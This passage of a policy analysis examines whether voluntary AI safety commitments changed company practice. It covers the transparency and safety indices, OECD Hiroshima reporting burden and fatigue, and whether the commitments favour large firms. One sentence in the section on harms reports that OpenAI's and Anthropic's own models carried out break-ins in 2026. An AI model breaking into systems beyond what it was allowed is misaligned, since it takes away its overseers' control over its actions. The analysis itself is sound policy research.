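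Much of what the leading firms promised in 2023 probably recorded what they already did. That view is less convincing for the Seoul commitments, because nine firms that had no safety framework before the summit later published one. But nobody has properly measured the effect of either set of commitments.

### The evidence for the criticism

Critics made the argument as soon as the first seven firms signed. In Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments*, Brandie Nonnecke of UC Berkeley said the companies wanted to help develop "the test by which they will be graded". Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, thought the commitments' vague wording might reflect what the companies were willing to accept.

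The gaps in the 2023 text support the view that commitments record what firms already did. Ee and O'Brien noticed that it gave no guidance on when a firm should publish its model weights, beyond a promise to release them "only when intended". The signatories disagreed about this more than almost anything else. Meta let anyone download some of its best models, while most of the others were reluctant to do so, and a rule for or against release would have forced at least one firm to change.

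Even when a firm visibly keeps a promise, it can be hard to tell whether the promise changed what the firm did. The signatories promised to establish or join a forum for sharing safety practices, and five days later four of them launched the Frontier Model Forum. They can hardly have organised it in five days. They may have planned it because of their talks with the White House, or the pledge may have recorded a plan they already had before the talks.

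Some of the promises went beyond current practice. Nonnecke pointed to recent cuts in the trust and safety teams that the firms were now promising to empower. Only two firms could later show that they had empowered these teams.

The newsletter AI Central applied the criticism to the White House Accord of 2026, arguing that every signatory already operated all four of its layers. It cited safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight at "every frontier lab", but gave no evidence for individual companies. The claim looks too strong. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, though xAI hadn't answered its survey and may have had a team that outsiders couldn't see. An outside evaluation of a model also differs from an audit of the company's controls, and the institute had recommended an independent audit to Google DeepMind and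 an auditing mechanism to Meta. Anthropic's framework already included commitments to third-party audits, so the Accord probably required less new work from Anthropic than from the other three.

Firms didn't comply all that well, which is the obvious objection to critics who say the pledge listed only what firms already did. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) reported that it was unclear what the commitments had changed. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called adherence "patchy". If the critics were right, firms should have met nearly all of the items that Wang and colleagues checked, not about half, unless they were doing a lot that they never published.

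This is a good answer to the claim that the pledge contained nothing new, but it doesn't show that the pledge had an effect. If a firm promised a new practice but never adopted it, that promise didn't change what the firm did.

### Measuring additionality

Suppose researchers score two groups of firms on the same list of practices, once before a pledge and again two years later.

| | Before | After | Change |
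|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that signed | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| Firms that did not sign | 20% | 35% | +15 points |

The firms that signed the pledge gained 20 points, but the other firms gained 15 without signing, perhaps because customers demanded more or because testing tools got cheaper. If the signatories would have improved at least as much as the others without the pledge, it caused at most 5 of their 20 points. Economists call this calculation a difference in differences: (60 − 40) − (35 − 20) = 5.

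The 5-point estimate can still be wrong, because firms choose whether to sign. A company that is already hiring a red team can promise red-teaming at no extra cost, so firms that are about to improve are more likely to sign. If these signatories would have gained 20 points anyway, the pledge had no effect.

Copying produces the opposite error, because a pledge that outsiders copy widely will look weaker than it was. Suppose 6 of the other firms' 15 points came from imitating practices that the pledge had made standard. Without the pledge, those firms would have gained 9 points, and by the same reasoning the signatories would have gained 9 too. In that case, the pledge raised the signatories' score by 11 points and the others' by 6.

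The result even depends on the choice of scale. The signatories' score grew by half and the others' by three-quarters. If the signatories had matched that growth, they would have reached 70%, so someone comparing proportional growth could conclude that the pledge did harm.

Researchers can reduce these problems by checking whether the two groups were improving at the same rate before the pledge. They can also compare practices within a firm. The White House signatories promised to mark AI-made audio and images but not text, so faster progress on images than on text would be some evidence that the pledge had an effect (though text is also harder to watermark). Neither method helps if the score comes from public documents and the pledge prompts firms to write up what they were already doing.

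### Applying the test to the pledges

Wang and colleagues scored firms on the White House commitments only once, 17 months after the first signatures, and scored only signatories, so there are no scores from before signing to compare against. The July 2023 signatories outscored the later ones. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the early signatories' practices already fitted the text better, as the critics would predict.

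The Seoul commitments offer better evidence that commitments change what firms do. Seven of the nine new frameworks appeared in February or March 2025, around the deadline, and none has appeared since. A general trend towards openness would have spread them more evenly over time. Some firms may have been preparing for the EU's AI Act, but its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, so they don't explain the cluster around the Seoul deadline.

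Firms that didn't sign the Seoul commitments provide a rough comparison. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, both Chinese, had no published framework in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. But the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, haven't published one either, so signing has made no visible difference among Chinese developers. Signing seems to have affected firms in countries where governments, customers or journalists were likely to ask about the promise.

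This is evidence that commitments change what firms publish, but a new document can describe existing practices. METR notes that Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks emphasise risks in particular fields rather than catastrophic risks. A company could write such a framework mostly by collecting procedures it already has.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A before-and-after comparison needs repeated scores, and two projects have scored AI companies more than once. The older one, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, measures how much companies disclose about their main general-purpose models. Researchers at Stanford and other universities look for 100 pieces of information and award one point for each that a company discloses. In the latest edition, 34 points concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use. The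 figures below come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

| Edition | Companies scored | Mean score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers compiled the other six |

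Much of the apparent rise in firms' openness in 2024, after the 2023 pledge, came from a new method. The researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 points. Openness then appeared to fall.

The fall is also hard to interpret because the questions changed. The first two editions used the same 100 questions, while the third kept only nine of them unchanged, added 55 new ones and adapted the rest from the old list. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several questions stricter so that companies would have to disclose something useful. A company could once get a point for describing its model's capabilities in almost any terms, but now it has to list the ones it specifically trained the model to have.

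Some of the decline is probably real. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while Amazon lost only two points under the same new questions. Some companies also stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before, which stricter questions can't explain. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

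The index still can't show what effect a pledge had. Its first edition came out three months after the White House commitments, so it has no baseline from before them. It also covers many things that nobody promised, such as the pay of data workers and the water used in training. IBM's 95 is the highest score the index has recorded, yet IBM never published the framework for severe risks that it promised in Seoul.

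One question does closely match a promise in the White House text. A company gets the point only if it tests its model's risks before release and publishes the results at release. Of the six companies that had signed the White House commitments, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI got the point. Of the seven that had not signed, only AI21 Labs got it. The pledge may have caused this difference, but firms that were already careful may also have been more willing to sign.

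Wan and colleagues also found that firms that signed the EU code of practice scored slightly higher than those that did not. The code probably didn't cause much of this gap, because companies and researchers prepared their reports in May and June 2025, before the final code came out in July. Firms could still add disclosures in August and September, however.

The index itself had the clearest effect in these data. After seeing their draft scores in 2025, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 points, and their final scores were almost ten points higher on average. Eight of the 13 now describe how they protect their model weights from theft. Wang and colleagues had found nothing public on this from 11 of the 16 White House signatories, and Wan and colleagues attribute the better result partly to disclosures that companies made for the index. The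 two studies cover different firms, but researchers who asked a precise question and argued about the answer got information that a general promise had not produced.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more of the topics in the pledges. Its fourth edition, from July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute then averaged the grades. The table also shows which companies signed the two main pledges.

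| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score (A = 4.0) | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D | D- | 0.88 | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No | Yes |
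| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No | Yes |

The four companies that signed both pledges take the top four places, with an average of 2.07. The three that signed only the Seoul pledge average 0.62, slightly below the 0.67 of the two that signed neither. Nine companies are too few for a firm conclusion, but these numbers don't suggest that a signature alone makes a company safer. The top four are also richer than most of the others and have worked on safety for longer, which could explain their lead even if the pledges had no effect.

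The comparison is also partly circular. Three of the ten information-sharing indicators record whether a company reports under the G7 code, has signed the EU code and has joined the Seoul commitments. Signing therefore raises a company's grade directly, but the Seoul-only group still did no better.

Changes in grades between editions are also hard to interpret. The institute kept 35 indicators from the winter edition and added two, on serious incidents and military use, which may have lowered some grades. xAI's fall to an F coincided with its first failure to answer the survey. Five of eight companies took part in the survey for the winter edition (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*), and five of nine did in July. The institute must also take companies' official statements as true because it can't inspect their internal work. The first edition appeared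 in December 2024, after both pledges, so this index also has no baseline from before them.

### What a pledge can add to existing practice

Defenders can accept much of the criticism and still value a pledge, because once a company has written a practice down, outsiders can see when it retreats. The institute's report describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their promises to pause and gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models. Critics could hold these changes against them because the old wording was public. AI21 Labs' disclosures could have lapsed with hardly anyone noticing if an index hadn't recorded them.

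But visibility hasn't prevented these retreats. Axios read the report as suggesting that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

A stronger reply is that a pledge can spread good practice from leading companies to the rest. If it describes what Anthropic and OpenAI already do, it will change little at either company, but it could change a lot at a firm that has never written a framework. The followers are therefore the right place to look for changes caused by the pledge, and the nine new frameworks after Seoul are a real result. The Frontier Model Forum has also published technical guidance, partly to help firms carry out their commitments. But followers can sign and do very little, as Mistral's record shows.

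Written practices also give legislators something to work from. METR compares the companies' frameworks with two texts that cover the same ground, both written after Anthropic published the first framework in 2023. California's SB 53 makes large developers "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic risk. The EU code requires measurable levels of risk, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. It helps legislators if a pledge restates existing practice, because they then know that firms can do what it describes. But a law that copies easy promises will also change little unless legislators tighten the wording, as the EU's drafters did by requiring measurable levels.

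### Has any commitment reduced harm?

No study appears to have linked an AI safety commitment to fewer or less serious harms. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of the policies were too recent to provide much evidence on how well voluntary or mandatory approaches work. The AI Safety Index grades companies on current harms, but it relies mainly on benchmark tests and publicly reported incidents, which the institute thinks probably understate the harm. The index also does not measure whether keeping or breaking a commitment affected safety.

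Such a study would be difficult because AI has no record of harms that covers every developer consistently. Researchers have compared members and non-members of voluntary programmes in older industries, where they could often count emissions or accidents. Companies that look for incidents and disclose them will also appear to have more. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the two highest grades in the index, both reported break-ins by their own models in 2026. A simple count could therefore make the firms with the most detailed commitments look the most dangerous.

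## How heavy is the reporting, and is there evidence of fatigue?

Companies have told researchers that the main international questionnaire for AI developers is long, repetitive and hard to complete, but there is little evidence that they have tired of answering it. The OECD runs this questionnaire to monitor the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. Of the 25 organisations that answered it in 2025, 16 had answered again by the end of November 2026. They include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which face more reporting demands than most. The amount of work involved is harder to judge, because the OECD's estimate probably leaves out much of it and neither of the main independent studies measured it.

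### What the OECD asks

The G7's 2023 code lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, such as identifying risks, reporting publicly and marking AI-made content. In 2024, the G7 asked the OECD for a way to monitor who was following the code. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* describes a trial that summer in which 20 organisations tested a draft of the monitoring method.

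The OECD launched the finished questionnaire on 7 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies that had promised to take part. All 13 took part, 12 in April and Amazon in October.

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) wrote the fullest independent study of the first round, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process). The study was a joint project of two American research groups, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They count 39 questions in seven sections. The first four cover finding risks, managing them, documenting AI systems, and governance inside the company. The other three cover marking AI-made content, safety research, and benefits to society. The OECD set no page limit, and a company could describe one model, all its systems or a mixture.

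The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report at least once every 12 months. If it doesn't, the OECD may remove it from the page that displays participants' names and logos. OECD staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered everything and that its links work, but not whether its answers are true.

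### How a company answers one question

The work of completing the original version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* came from its open-ended questions. In one, the OECD asked each organisation to "describe how your organization conducts testing (e.g., red-teaming)" to decide whether a system is fit to leave development, and provided an empty box for the answer.

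To answer a question about testing, the employee coordinating a chatbot maker's report would probably start with the head of red-teaming, who knows which tests the team ran. The question also covers the decision to proceed after testing, so someone who attends release meetings has to explain what happens when a test goes badly. A security specialist then removes anything that would help an attacker. A lawyer checks the wording, because the OECD publishes answers in full and holds the company solely responsible for them. Finally, someone senior has to approve the text, because by submitting a report the company confirms it has all the necessary internal authorisations.

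The coordinator also has to decide what the question leaves open, such as whether to cover the chatbot alone or every product the company sells. If the company built the chatbot on another firm's model, it could answer as a developer or as a user of AI. The company might also want credit for tests it has planned but not yet run.

A complete answer might be two sentences and a link to a system card, or a full page that names the tests, the pass marks and the person who can block a release. Some other questions are much quicker to answer, such as a yes-or-no question about whether the organisation uses incident reports to identify risks.

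### What the first reports contained

Bogen and colleagues reviewed the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025. They also surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed designers of the questionnaire, civil society groups and practitioners at large companies.

The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Half were 17 pages or shorter, which is less than half a page per question. Bogen and colleagues' appendix lists 60 pages for Microsoft, 30 for OpenAI, 28 for Google and 10 for Anthropic.

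About a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other documents, and about a third referred readers back to their own earlier answers. Most answers were too general to verify. Organisations often didn't separate what they were doing from what they planned to do, and they rarely gave figures such as error rates. This was partly because many of the OECD's questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer without explaining how.

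A lack of time does not seem to be the main reason for the thin answers. Bogen and colleagues found that some of the leading model developers, despite having the staff to write more, gave less detail and pointed to documents they had already published. Smaller organisations with less published material tended to answer directly, although many had little to report about governance. A link to a long system card can be more informative than a paragraph on the reporting form, but the company can change or delete the linked page, and a reader who wants to compare 24 organisations has to search through 24 sets of documents.

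Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers had joined Amazon's cloud business by the time the study came out. These ties are a reason for some caution, though the finding about leading developers is unflattering to the donors.

### What the reporters thought

*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, a University of Tokyo working paper by Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), gives the best account of what reporting is like. In April and May 2025 they interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, seven of them Japanese and four American. Most interviewees had drafted their company's answers.

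Reporting took much more effort for some companies than for others. Some mostly rearranged information they had already published, while others had to collect new information from their own departments. Several Japanese companies struggled to explain the project internally and coordinate the departments involved.

Many interviewees also said this coordination improved their company's internal governance, since people from different teams had to agree on who was responsible for what to write a single answer. Some of the hours companies spend on a report therefore go into work a careful company should do anyway.

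Several interviewees complained that the questionnaire was too long, repetitive and difficult to complete. Many were unsure what some questions meant or how much detail to give. Some wanted a word or page limit, partly for the sake of readers, because reports ran up to 60 pages.

The strongest objections came at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, when the researchers presented a sample ranking of the reports. Some participants feared that scores would discourage companies from taking part. Ema and colleagues largely agreed and warned that companies would focus on raising their scores. They proposed giving companies credit for openness when they submit a report.

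The companies' objection to crude rankings is reasonable, because a voluntary scheme that embarrasses its members could drive them away. But companies that report have an obvious interest in avoiding comparison, and scoring can draw out more information, as it did with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Ema and colleagues also heard only from companies that had finished a report, and a company that gave up halfway might have had a different complaint.

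### Hours and money

On its page for the pilot of the second version, the OECD estimates that the questionnaire takes three to four hours, "depending on the availability of information and internal coordination". At the original length of 39 questions, four hours would allow about six minutes per question. That might be enough to type the answers, but it wouldn't cover the meetings and legal review that the chatbot company needed.

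The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate how far off the OECD's estimate could be. Suppose one employee spends a 40-hour week coordinating and drafting, eight specialists each give four hours, and lawyers and managers spend a total of eight hours on the final text. That adds up to 80 hours, 20 times the OECD's upper estimate. At $100 an hour, the report would cost $8,000. A second report should cost less because the company can start from its first one.

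Better numbers would be easy to collect. Ema and colleagues heard about the effort involved but don't say how many hours it took. Bogen and colleagues asked organisations to describe their experience of reporting, but none of their published survey questions is about hours or money. Neither study separates the extra time and money spent on reporting from what companies were already spending on their existing practices. For a company that red-teams its models anyway, only the time spent writing about the red-teaming should count.

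Legal risk is the hardest part of the reporting burden to estimate. A false or careless public statement could cause a company more trouble than the work of writing it, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague answers. Those answers would make a report look thin even if the staff had enough time to write it.

### How much the demands overlap

AI companies answer similar questions in several places. The table compares the Hiroshima questionnaire with the companies' own safety frameworks, the safety chapter of the EU code of practice, California's SB 53 and the two outside indices.

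| Subject | Hiroshima questionnaire | Safety frameworks | EU code | California's SB 53 | Outside indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company tests for risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for catastrophic risks | Yes |
| Security | Yes | Nearly all | Yes | Yes, for model weights | Yes |
| Serious incidents | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who is responsible inside the company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
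| Marking AI-made content | Yes | No | No; the AI Act handles it separately | No | Some |
| Research and benefits to society | Yes | Rarely | No | No | Safety research only |

The first four subjects appear almost everywhere, but a company can't paste the same answer into each document. On testing, for example, the OECD asks companies to describe their general approach. A safety framework states which tests must happen and when. Researchers for the transparency index look for the results of tests on one model. The same red team can supply the facts for all three, but someone still has to select and rewrite them for each.

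The only detailed measurement of overlap covers the EU's rules. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter report that CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared the new version of the Hiroshima questionnaire with the AI Act and the code of practice in June 2026. It found that 80% of the questions concern something the EU also regulates, and that 58% of those match the EU requirement strongly or partly, or about 46% of the whole questionnaire. A company that complies with EU law therefore has a good start on nearly half of its Hiroshima report.

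Companies do complain about inconsistent rules. Paula Goldman of Salesforce, writing in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, argues that countries' differing definitions of risk and transparency create "compliance headaches". Her complaint is mostly about regulation, and she presents the Hiroshima questionnaire as part of the solution. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) also welcomed it as a common format. So at least some companies think another questionnaire could reduce the total burden if enough governments accepted it.

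### What would count as fatigue

Reporting fatigue is a fall in participation, or in the quality of answers, caused by the number or length of reporting demands. Burdensome reporting doesn't always cause fatigue, because a company can find a report tedious and still complete it properly every year.

Survey researchers study fatigue mostly as an effect of questionnaire length. As people tire of a long questionnaire, they skip questions, write shorter answers, tick the same box repeatedly or give up. In sustainability reporting, companies complain more about the number of questionnaires, because investors, customers and rating agencies each send them a different one on similar topics.

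If long questionnaires cause fatigue, a company's answers should get worse towards the end. If the number of requests causes it, the companies that receive the most should be the first to drop out or answer less carefully.

Other problems can look just like fatigue, so it helps to know what else each would predict.

| Explanation | What it would look like | How to distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Past reporters stop, or write less | They blame the workload, and return when the form gets shorter |
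| Low awareness | Few organisations report at all | Organisations that don't report have barely heard of the scheme |
| Weak incentives | Organisations know about the scheme but put it off | They report when a customer or government asks |
| Unwillingness to disclose | Reports are vague or consist of links | Companies with plenty of staff are vague too, especially on sensitive subjects |

### Version 2.0

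The OECD launched a new version of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, partly to deal with the complaints. According to its launch announcement (OECD, 2026), organisations from seven countries tested it first. The new version separates model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems in their work), so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It is also more structured and includes questions about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

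In the first question of the original reporting framework, for example, the OECD asked how an organisation defines or classifies AI risks, and left a box for the answer. The *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* keeps almost the same question but adds a list of possible practices to tick, such as maintaining an internal taxonomy of risks. Symbols beside the question show which kinds of organisation should answer it.

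Tick-boxes save time and let the OECD count practices instead of interpreting paragraphs. In the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi report that 26 of 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessments that go beyond the model to the tools, data and systems an agent can reach. Nobody has checked whether the organisations do these things, but the figures are more specific than most findings from the first round.

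### Who reported again

The reporting dates at first suggest severe fatigue. Twenty organisations reported between February and May 2025, and none reported again within a year. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by an American policy group, showed 25 reporting organisations on 4 May 2026, the same number as at the end of 2025.

The redesign of the questionnaire is a much better explanation. In March 2026 the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* stated that version 2.0 would be available shortly. A sensible company would wait for the new form rather than complete the old one a few weeks before it expired.

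Version 2.0 attracted 35 reports in about six months, compared with 25 for the original in its first year. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026, and four more organisations had reported by 30 November, according to the OECD's list. The OECD had asked organisations to report by 1 September if they wanted to be part of its next analysis, but it hasn't said how many of the 31 met that date. It has since moved the cut-off to 15 January 2027.

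The same list shows which of the first 25 organisations came back.

| First-round reporters | Position on 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Data Privacy and AI, Fayston Preparatory School, Fujitsu, Google (probably), Hitachi, Infosys, KDDI, MGOIT, Microsoft, NEC, NTT, OpenAI, Rakuten, Salesforce, TELUS | Reported again |
| KYP.ai, Preferred Networks, SoftBank | Overdue, but pledged in May to report |
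| ABEJA, Amazon | Pledged in May to report; overdue by a month or less |
| Milestone | About six weeks overdue; no pledge |
| TELUS Digital | Overdue, though its parent company, TELUS, reported |
| AI21 Labs, West Lake | Overdue; no pledge |

Google's entry is inferred from an American report that appears in each round of the list without a company name. The 2025 report must be Google's, because every other reporter is named, so the 2026 one probably is too.

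Anthropic and NTT were missing from the list of pledges that the OECD published at the launch, but both reported within months. The companies that face the most demands elsewhere mostly returned as well, the opposite of what we would expect if too many requests were causing fatigue. Amazon is the main exception, and its report was not long overdue.

AI21 Labs is perhaps the best candidate for reporting fatigue. It hasn't renewed its Hiroshima report, and in 2025 it stopped disclosing some facts it had given the transparency index a year earlier. But the company might instead have become less interested in openness, and nobody has published an account of why it stopped.

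The OECD named 55 organisations that had promised to use version 2.0, and about 20 of them had done so by 30 November. Ten of the 15 that had reported before did so again, compared with only about ten of the 40 that had never reported.

Organisations that had already completed the questionnaire followed through more than twice as often as those that hadn't. If it exhausted people, the experienced organisations should have been more reluctant. The comparison isn't perfect, since an experienced reporter has an old report to update and may have more staff, and the other 30 newcomers may submit their reports by January. But it fits better with reporting being hard to start than hard to continue.

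### Are the answers getting thinner?

Nobody appears to have compared the same organisation's reports from 2025 and 2026. The vague answers that Bogen and colleagues found came from the first round, before anyone had done the questionnaire twice, so they can't show that answers got worse over time. Respondents may still have tired while filling in a single long form, which could explain why they so often referred back to earlier answers. But they may also have done this because the OECD asked the same thing twice, as several reporting organisations complained.

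Page counts won't show whether companies are fatigued either, because version 2.0 replaces some paragraphs with tick-boxes, which should shorten a report even if the company puts in the same effort. A better comparison would take ten questions that appear in both versions and check whether each company still names its tests, the people responsible and any results. It would also compare answers near the beginning of each report with those near the end.

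### Other reasons for staying away

Low awareness plays a part. About half of the respondents to the Brookings survey knew of the framework but not in detail. Bogen and colleagues recruited them through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels about AI, so businesses in general probably know even less. Ema and colleagues' interviewees said that even their own co-workers didn't understand why the report mattered.

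The evidence for weak incentives is stronger. Seventeen organisations advised the OECD on the original design, so they must have known about it, yet fewer than half of them reported in the first round. Some of those that didn't, such as the French testing laboratory LNE and SaferAI, weren't obvious candidates to report, but Meta and Mistral were. Neither company appears in the list for either round, although Mistral pledged in May 2026 to report.

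Organisations also seem more likely to take part when their own government promotes the scheme. Japan started the Hiroshima process, and Japanese organisations submitted more first-round reports than those of any other country. No French organisation reported in that round. France held the G7 presidency when the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris, and ten of the 19 organisations that have reported for the first time since then are French. French companies are more likely to have reported in 2026 because somebody asked them to than because they had recovered from fatigue in 2025.

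Unwillingness to disclose best explains why the richest developers gave general answers, but it is harder to prove, because a company with nothing to hide may also prefer to link to documents it has already written. The OECD could learn a lot by asking the nine first-round organisations that haven't returned, and the pledgers that haven't reported, to choose one of three reasons, "too much work", "no benefit" or "too sensitive".

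### Shorter forms and shared reports

Even without proof of fatigue, companies shouldn't have to write the same thing five times. Bogen and colleagues suggest clearer questions, examples of good answers and a "HAIP-lite" for organisations that can't manage the full form. They would also consider linking updates to big changes, such as a serious incident or a jump in a model's abilities, instead of to fixed dates. A company with nothing new to report could then skip an update, but it would also decide what counts as a big change.

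Making the form easier can remove the most useful information. A company that ticks "we conduct red-teaming" reveals almost nothing, since every serious developer does some. It would be more useful to know how long the testers had, what they found and whether the findings delayed the release. The OECD kept free-text boxes beside several of the tick-boxes in version 2.0, which is a sensible compromise if companies fill them in. Bogen and colleagues also want companies to answer inside the form, even if they only paste text from their own documents. This takes a few minutes more than adding a link, but it leaves a fixed record that readers can compare with the next year's.

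A more ambitious remedy is to let one report satisfy several authorities. The European Commission proposed something similar in its draft guidance on incidents involving high-risk AI systems, a different category from frontier models. Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Draft Guidance Issued On Serious Incident Reporting* explains that if another EU law already requires an equivalent incident report, the company generally has to report only violations of fundamental rights under the AI Act. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance For Serious AI Incidents* (2025) describes this as a way to reduce "reporting fatigue", but the law firm treats fatigue as a risk to avoid and cites no evidence that companies already suffer from it.

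Recognition saves the most work when two authorities need the same facts, but a report written for one may leave out what the other needs. A power company's report on a blackout, for example, might give the cause as "software failure" without explaining how the AI system came to make the mistake.

Frontier developers' reports also have different readers. A Hiroshima report is public, but much of what a company gives the EU's AI Office is confidential. If the OECD accepted a confidential EU filing in place of its own questionnaire, the company would save time, but customers and researchers would lose the public report. The OECD doesn't currently offer this, and states that taking part in its scheme is not equivalent to complying with any other.

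A company could keep one dated file describing its tests, security, incidents and lines of responsibility, and draw on it for every form. This would lose much less information than using one report for all of them, because the company would still write separate answers where the questions differ, and readers could still see those answers. Authorities could help by agreeing on definitions and using the same wording where they want the same fact.

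## Do voluntary commitments favour large firms?

Large firms find safety reporting easier than small ones do, and a few have helped write the commitments they signed. But nobody appears to have shown that a voluntary AI commitment has caused a smaller company to lose customers, investment or a place in the market.

A commitment could help a large firm in three ways. It may cost the firm less relative to its size. Customers and governments may trust the firm more than a rival that can't afford the same paperwork. And if legislators later turn the commitment into law, the firms that shaped it will start with rules that suit them.

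### The fixed-cost argument

Much of the cost of reporting is fixed, meaning that it doesn't grow with the company. Any firm that reports needs somebody who understands the questions, a lawyer to check the answers and a manager to approve them, however many customers it has.

Suppose a programme of testing, auditing and reporting costs every company $500,000 a year (an invented figure).

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
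|---|---|
| $10 million | 5% |
| $100 million | 0.5% |
| $1 billion | 0.05% |
| $10 billion | 0.005% |

The smallest firm spends a thousand times as large a share of its revenue on the programme as the biggest firm does. This comparison overstates the difference, because a big firm has more models to test and more products to describe. But even if the programme costs the $10 billion firm $20 million, that is 0.2% of its revenue, a twenty-fifth of the smallest firm's share. Smaller firms spend a larger share of their revenue as long as costs grow more slowly than revenue.

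Most of that money would pay for the practices, not for describing them. The 80-hour Hiroshima report in the earlier example would cost $8,000, or 0.08% of the revenue of a $10 million firm, which is too little to keep anyone out of a market. An outside auditor or a full-time red team could cost far more. A very small company may be shorter of time than of money. If one of its nine employees spends a week coordinating a report, it loses a ninth of its workforce for that week.

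A small firm can also avoid the cost of a voluntary scheme by not joining. Declining harms the firm only if customers or governments hold it against the firm, or if the scheme later becomes compulsory. So the difference in cost can't by itself push a firm out of the market. Critics who conclude that reporting protects incumbents simply because it is expensive have not shown that either condition holds.

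### Who reported to the OECD

The Hiroshima reports offer the best evidence on who takes part. Of the 24 organisations that had reported by late November 2025, Bogen and colleagues classed 18 as large, with at least 250 employees. Three were medium-sized, with 50 to 249 employees, three were micro enterprises, with fewer than ten, and none had between ten and 49.

Many smaller developers wrote detailed answers about risk assessment and testing but said little about governance. Bogen and colleagues suggest that this may reflect limited resources and less mature organisations. A short answer can also be accurate, since a company with eight employees and a founder who approves every release has no risk committee to describe. The more questions a form includes about boards, escalation paths and independent safety teams, the more careless such a company will look beside a bank or a telephone operator.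 Bogen and colleagues recommend asking about all three but warn that asking for too much detail could put small companies off.

People consulted about the OECD's reporting questionnaire said small firms might struggle to complete it. Deciding how to answer the open-ended questions took time, and small firms may lack staff who know AI policy. A firm that builds a product on another company's model often can't see how that company chose its data or managed its risks, so it can't answer questions about either. The OECD designed version 2.0 of the questionnaire partly to make reporting simpler for small and medium-sized firms.

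None of this proves that the questionnaire kept small firms out, because large companies also build most of the advanced models. The count of reporters also doesn't show how many organisations of each size could have reported. If 60 large organisations and 20 smaller ones had advanced AI systems worth reporting on, the 18 large reporters and the six smaller ones would each make up 30% of their group, which is consistent with no disadvantage. If there were 300 smaller organisations instead, only 2% of them would have reported, which is consistent with a severe disadvantage.

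The second possibility is more realistic if the eligible group includes every start-up that uses an advanced model, as the OECD's rules allow. But many of those start-ups may never have heard of the scheme, or may have assumed it was meant for companies that make the models. Having ample resources doesn't guarantee that a firm will report on time either, since Amazon and SoftBank were both overdue with their reports.

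### Does a report make customers trust a firm?

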